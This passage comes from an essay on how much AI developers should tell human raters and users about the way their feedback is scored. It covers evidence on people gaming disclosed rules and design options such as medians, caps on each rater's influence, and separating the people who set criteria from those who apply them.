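| Standard | 4.00 | 4.93 |
| Robust | 3.80 | 4.31 |

The latest full analysis, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), estimates that disclosure worsened performance by 23% under the standard rule and 9.3% under the robust one. The second estimate has a standard error of 4.2 percentage points, so the true loss could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 18%. The robust rule also did slightly better than the standard one when both were hidden, so it is a sensible choice even for a developer that plans to keep its rule secret but worries about leaks.

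The experiment has limits as a guide to AI training. The participants were trying to earn money, not to influence a model, and phone use predicted income poorly to begin with, explaining only about 3% of the differences between people. The results are most relevant to disclosing how raters are scored and paid.

Suppose a vendor scores raters on the time they spend on each task, the length of their comments, and their accuracy on gold questions. A rater who knows this can leave a task open while idle or pad her comments. Faking accuracy is much harder if she doesn't know which questions are gold questions. The vendor could pay a few raters to change each behavior separately, see which behaviors they change most easily, and then publish a scoring rule that relies mainly on the others.

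Before disclosing a formula, an organization that collects ratings should estimate the damage, since it can't make raters forget the formula afterward. The method Björkegren and colleagues used in Kenya can predict this damage, but its predictions were too optimistic. In their 2020 analysis, they predicted that moving from a hidden standard rule to a disclosed robust one would reduce performance by at most 4% across all targets, but the actual reduction was about 8%.

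A survey is cheaper than an experiment but may not work as well. When Björkegren and colleagues used hypothetical questions to estimate how easily people could change each behavior, the resulting rule kept about four fifths of the predicted benefit for income but had no benefit for intelligence.

### Don't raters guess the rule anyway?

One objection to secrecy is that people adapt to hidden rules too, and guess them wrong. In the Kenyan experiment by Björkegren and colleagues, only 38.5% of the estimated changes in behavior went in the direction the rule rewarded when it was hidden, compared with 75.4% when it was disclosed. People who had to act like high earners without knowing the rule made fewer calls and sent more texts on average, which lowered their pay, though these averages are noisy.

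Wrong guesses about the rule did less harm than accurate knowledge of it, though. Disclosing the standard rule raised the typical error for income from $3.24 to $3.87. When people guess differently, their errors may partly cancel out, which doesn't happen when everyone knows the rule and shifts their answers in the same direction.

This is less reassuring if raters share the same wrong guess. If most raters on a project believe that reviewers favor long answers, they will choose long answers even when they prefer short ones, and collecting more votes won't remove the bias. The developer may not notice it, because the raters will agree with each other.

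A lab could ask raters how they think the scoring works and correct any mistakes. Telling them "Choosing the longer answer doesn't improve your score" removes a harmful belief while revealing almost nothing they could exploit. Google similarly states that search ratings don't directly change a page's rank. Telling raters what doesn't count is probably among the safest disclosures, if it is true, but nobody seems to have tested it on people who rate AI outputs.

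### When vague incentives work better

Sometimes a developer wants raters to be unsure. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, studied a worker whose employer needs her to do two tasks. She knows which one is easier for her, but her employer doesn't.

Suppose a rater works ten hours a week and can spend each hour checking facts or writing comments, earning one point an hour for either task. If the company pays $10 a point for both and she finds comments easier, she will write comments all week. A colleague who finds checking easier will only check facts.

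Now suppose the company says that a coin toss at the end of the week will decide which task pays $18 a point and which pays $2.

| Hours on comments | Hours on facts | Pay if comments win | Pay if facts win | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | $180 | $20 | $100 |
| 7 | 3 | $132 | $68 | $100 |
| 5 | 5 | $100 | $100 | $100 |

Her average pay is $100 however she divides her time, but she can avoid the risk by dividing it equally. If she has rent to pay and only slightly prefers writing comments, she will probably do that. In the experiments by Danz and colleagues, a similar wish to play safe led students to report false probabilities. Here it leads the rater to do what the company wants, because the company is paying for her effort rather than her opinion.

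Ederer and colleagues trace the idea of hiding the weights to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study everything if they couldn't know which parts an exam would cover. They also report that when the magazine U.S. News published the weights behind its law school rankings, some schools cut their number of full-time students to raise their median test scores, or created jobs for their own graduates.

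But when the rule is uncertain, the rater's pay depends partly on luck unless she balances her time perfectly, and the company may have to pay her more to accept this. Ederer and colleagues prove that a clear rule is better if the employer already knows which task the worker prefers, if her dislike of risk is too weak to change her behavior, or if the employer doesn't much need the two tasks in balance. A vague rule works best when workers only slightly prefer one task and strongly dislike risk, and when the employer can measure performance accurately.

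Their comparison also covers only simple pay rules, in which every point on a task is worth the same amount. A developer could instead announce that raters need at least four points on each task to get a bonus. This might achieve much of the same balance without a lottery, and would be fairer to people who depend on the money. Hidden pay weights could also conflict with the legal duty in Europe to tell workers how important each factor is.

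Even in the original scheme, the rater knows both tasks, both possible rates and how the company will choose between them. She lacks only the result of a coin toss that hasn't happened yet. This supports withholding a random detail, such as which answers the company will audit, but not keeping the whole scoring system secret.

### A rule that may need to be secret

Some rules stop working if people understand them. Cai and Li (2025) propose such a rule in *Users as Annotators* for the comparisons that ChatGPT and similar products occasionally show users. These users know best whether an answer solves their problem, but some click at random. The company can't easily test them with gold questions because users write their own prompts.

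Cai and Li suggest taking the two answers from different models, one of which is known to be stronger. An attentive user should choose the stronger model's answer more often than not, while a careless one will choose it about half the time:

P(user chooses the stronger model) = 1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

Here μ is the share of comparisons in which careful users prefer the stronger model, and η is a user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If μ is 70%, a fully attentive user chooses the stronger model 70% of the time, and a fully inattentive one chooses it 50% of the time. The company estimates each user's η from her past choices and trains only on labels from users whose estimated η is high enough.

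This takes a fair number of comparisons. Suppose the company keeps everyone who chose the stronger model at least 12 times out of 20. By chance, about a quarter of the careless users will pass, and about 11% of the fully attentive ones will fail.

A company using the rule can also mistake unusual taste for carelessness. In their main analysis, Cai and Li assume that μ is the same for everyone, though they suggest grouping users when it isn't. If the weaker model writes shorter answers, a user who wants short answers may choose it half the time and appear to be choosing at random. The company would then discard her votes and train the model to write longer answers.

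#### What would disclosure do to it?

Cai and Li's users are either attentive or casual, and none tries to gain influence. Suppose the company told everyone that it trusts people who prefer the stronger model. Casual users probably wouldn't change their behavior, since they have no reason to care whether their clicks count. Users who want to influence the model would be the most likely to respond.

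Such a user could look for signs of the stronger model, such as better formatting or more detail, and choose that model's answer even when she prefers the other. With μ at 70%, the weaker model writes the better answer in 30% of comparisons. An honest user can tell the company something it doesn't already expect in those comparisons, but the disclosed rule would discourage her from answering honestly.

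It could also help a user who wants to promote a product. She could correctly identify the stronger model in 80 out of 100 comparisons and choose it each time, then use the other 20 to favor answers that mention her company's product. Because she would choose the stronger model at least 80% of the time, she would look more reliable than an honest, attentive user. The company collecting the feedback would keep all her labels, including the dishonest ones.

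Hiding which answer came from which model would help a little, but a user who can see both answers can often guess. The company could use two models that are harder to tell apart, but that would bring μ closer to 50%, and the company would need far more comparisons to separate careful users from careless ones.

The company can therefore reasonably keep at least the exact test secret. It can still tell users that their choices may train its models and that it uses statistical checks to exclude careless answers. Users can't learn from either statement which answer will lead the company to trust them. Because the test relies on secrecy, the company should also check periodically whether it still works, for example by having experts judge a sample of the comparisons.

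### Choosing how much to disclose

A developer can tell raters only part of how their judgments will be weighted and used, or it can change the weighting rule so that knowing it is less useful for manipulating the results.

#### Publish the rule but not the current weights

Raters can object to an unfair formula if they know how the developer calculates their weights. If the developer keeps the resulting numbers private, a group that wants to manipulate the data won't know which of its members have the most influence. But a rater whose weight is too low because of a mistake can't find out.

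Keeping weights private works only if the developer also keeps the individual ratings private, since X's published data let anyone estimate the numbers it left out. It also does little to fix a bad formula. If the formula rewards agreement with the majority, a rater can exploit it without seeing her weight. If her weight doesn't depend on her answers, Wojtowicz and colleagues' result suggests she may gain nothing by lying, even if she knows her weight. Private weights are therefore most useful against organized groups, and the evidence for them is mainly theoretical.

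#### Explain the rule after the work is done

If a developer discloses a rule only after the ratings are in, raters can't exploit it, but they can still check whether the developer treated them fairly. They can't use the information to decide whether to take the job, so late disclosure suits technical details, such as how the developer removed outliers, but not the purpose of the work or the grounds for dismissal.

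It also protects only one round if the developer uses the same rule again. X's 48-hour delay shows that a short wait can achieve little when older data still predict newer cases well. To guard against this problem, the Kenyan team never gave anyone a hidden challenge after she had seen the disclosed rule for the same target. A vendor can do the same by explaining gold questions only after retiring them.

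#### Cap each rater's influence

Capping each rater's share of the comparisons limits the damage one person can do, whatever she knows about how her judgments will be used. For example, a developer could let no rater supply more than 2% of the comparisons on a sensitive subject. The developer would lose some work from its most productive raters, who may also be its best, and would have to hire more. For rare languages, a low cap may be impossible because too few raters can read them.

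X similarly recalculates scores without its most active raters, but Selvam and colleagues don't report how much this achieves by itself. Excluding the most active raters can't stop a group in which each account votes only once. A developer also has to prevent people from opening many accounts, and should assign raters to items at random.

#### Use medians

A developer that combines scores with a median can publish the rule, since a rater who wants the result to be close to her honest score gains nothing by exaggerating. But a majority of raters can still choose the result if they coordinate, as any three could in a group of five.

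The median also doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. If three raters think an answer is slightly too blunt and two find it deeply insulting, the median is "slightly too blunt". The guarantee against manipulation is also hard to extend to a whole model, even with the pessimistic median. Medians are therefore best for single scores, such as how harmful an answer is, and their use is supported more by theory than by experiments with raters.

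#### Separate the people who set the criteria from those who apply them

A public panel could decide that a chatbot may explain candidates' policies but must not recommend a candidate. Paid raters would then judge whether particular answers follow this rule. The panel could know everything about how its votes count, while the raters would need to know only the rule and how the company checks their work. A rater who wants to help her favorite candidate could still mark a recommendation as neutral. But a colleague could catch this by comparing the answer with the rule, which is much easier than showing that someone has lied about her own preference.

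This arrangement is slower and costs more, and raters still have to use judgment. For example, an answer that praises one candidate's policies and lists only the costs of another's may effectively recommend the first candidate without saying so. Whoever settles such cases could end up making the policy in practice, so raters should be able to send unclear cases back to the panel, which would then have to meet more than once.

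The evidence for this separation is indirect. OpenAI's switch to narrower questions about harm for InstructGPT suggests that raters can apply specific criteria more easily than broad ones, but it doesn't show that specific criteria reduce manipulation. A developer could test this by planting answers that clearly break the policy in favor of each candidate, then checking whether raters are more likely to pass the ones that favor the candidate they support.
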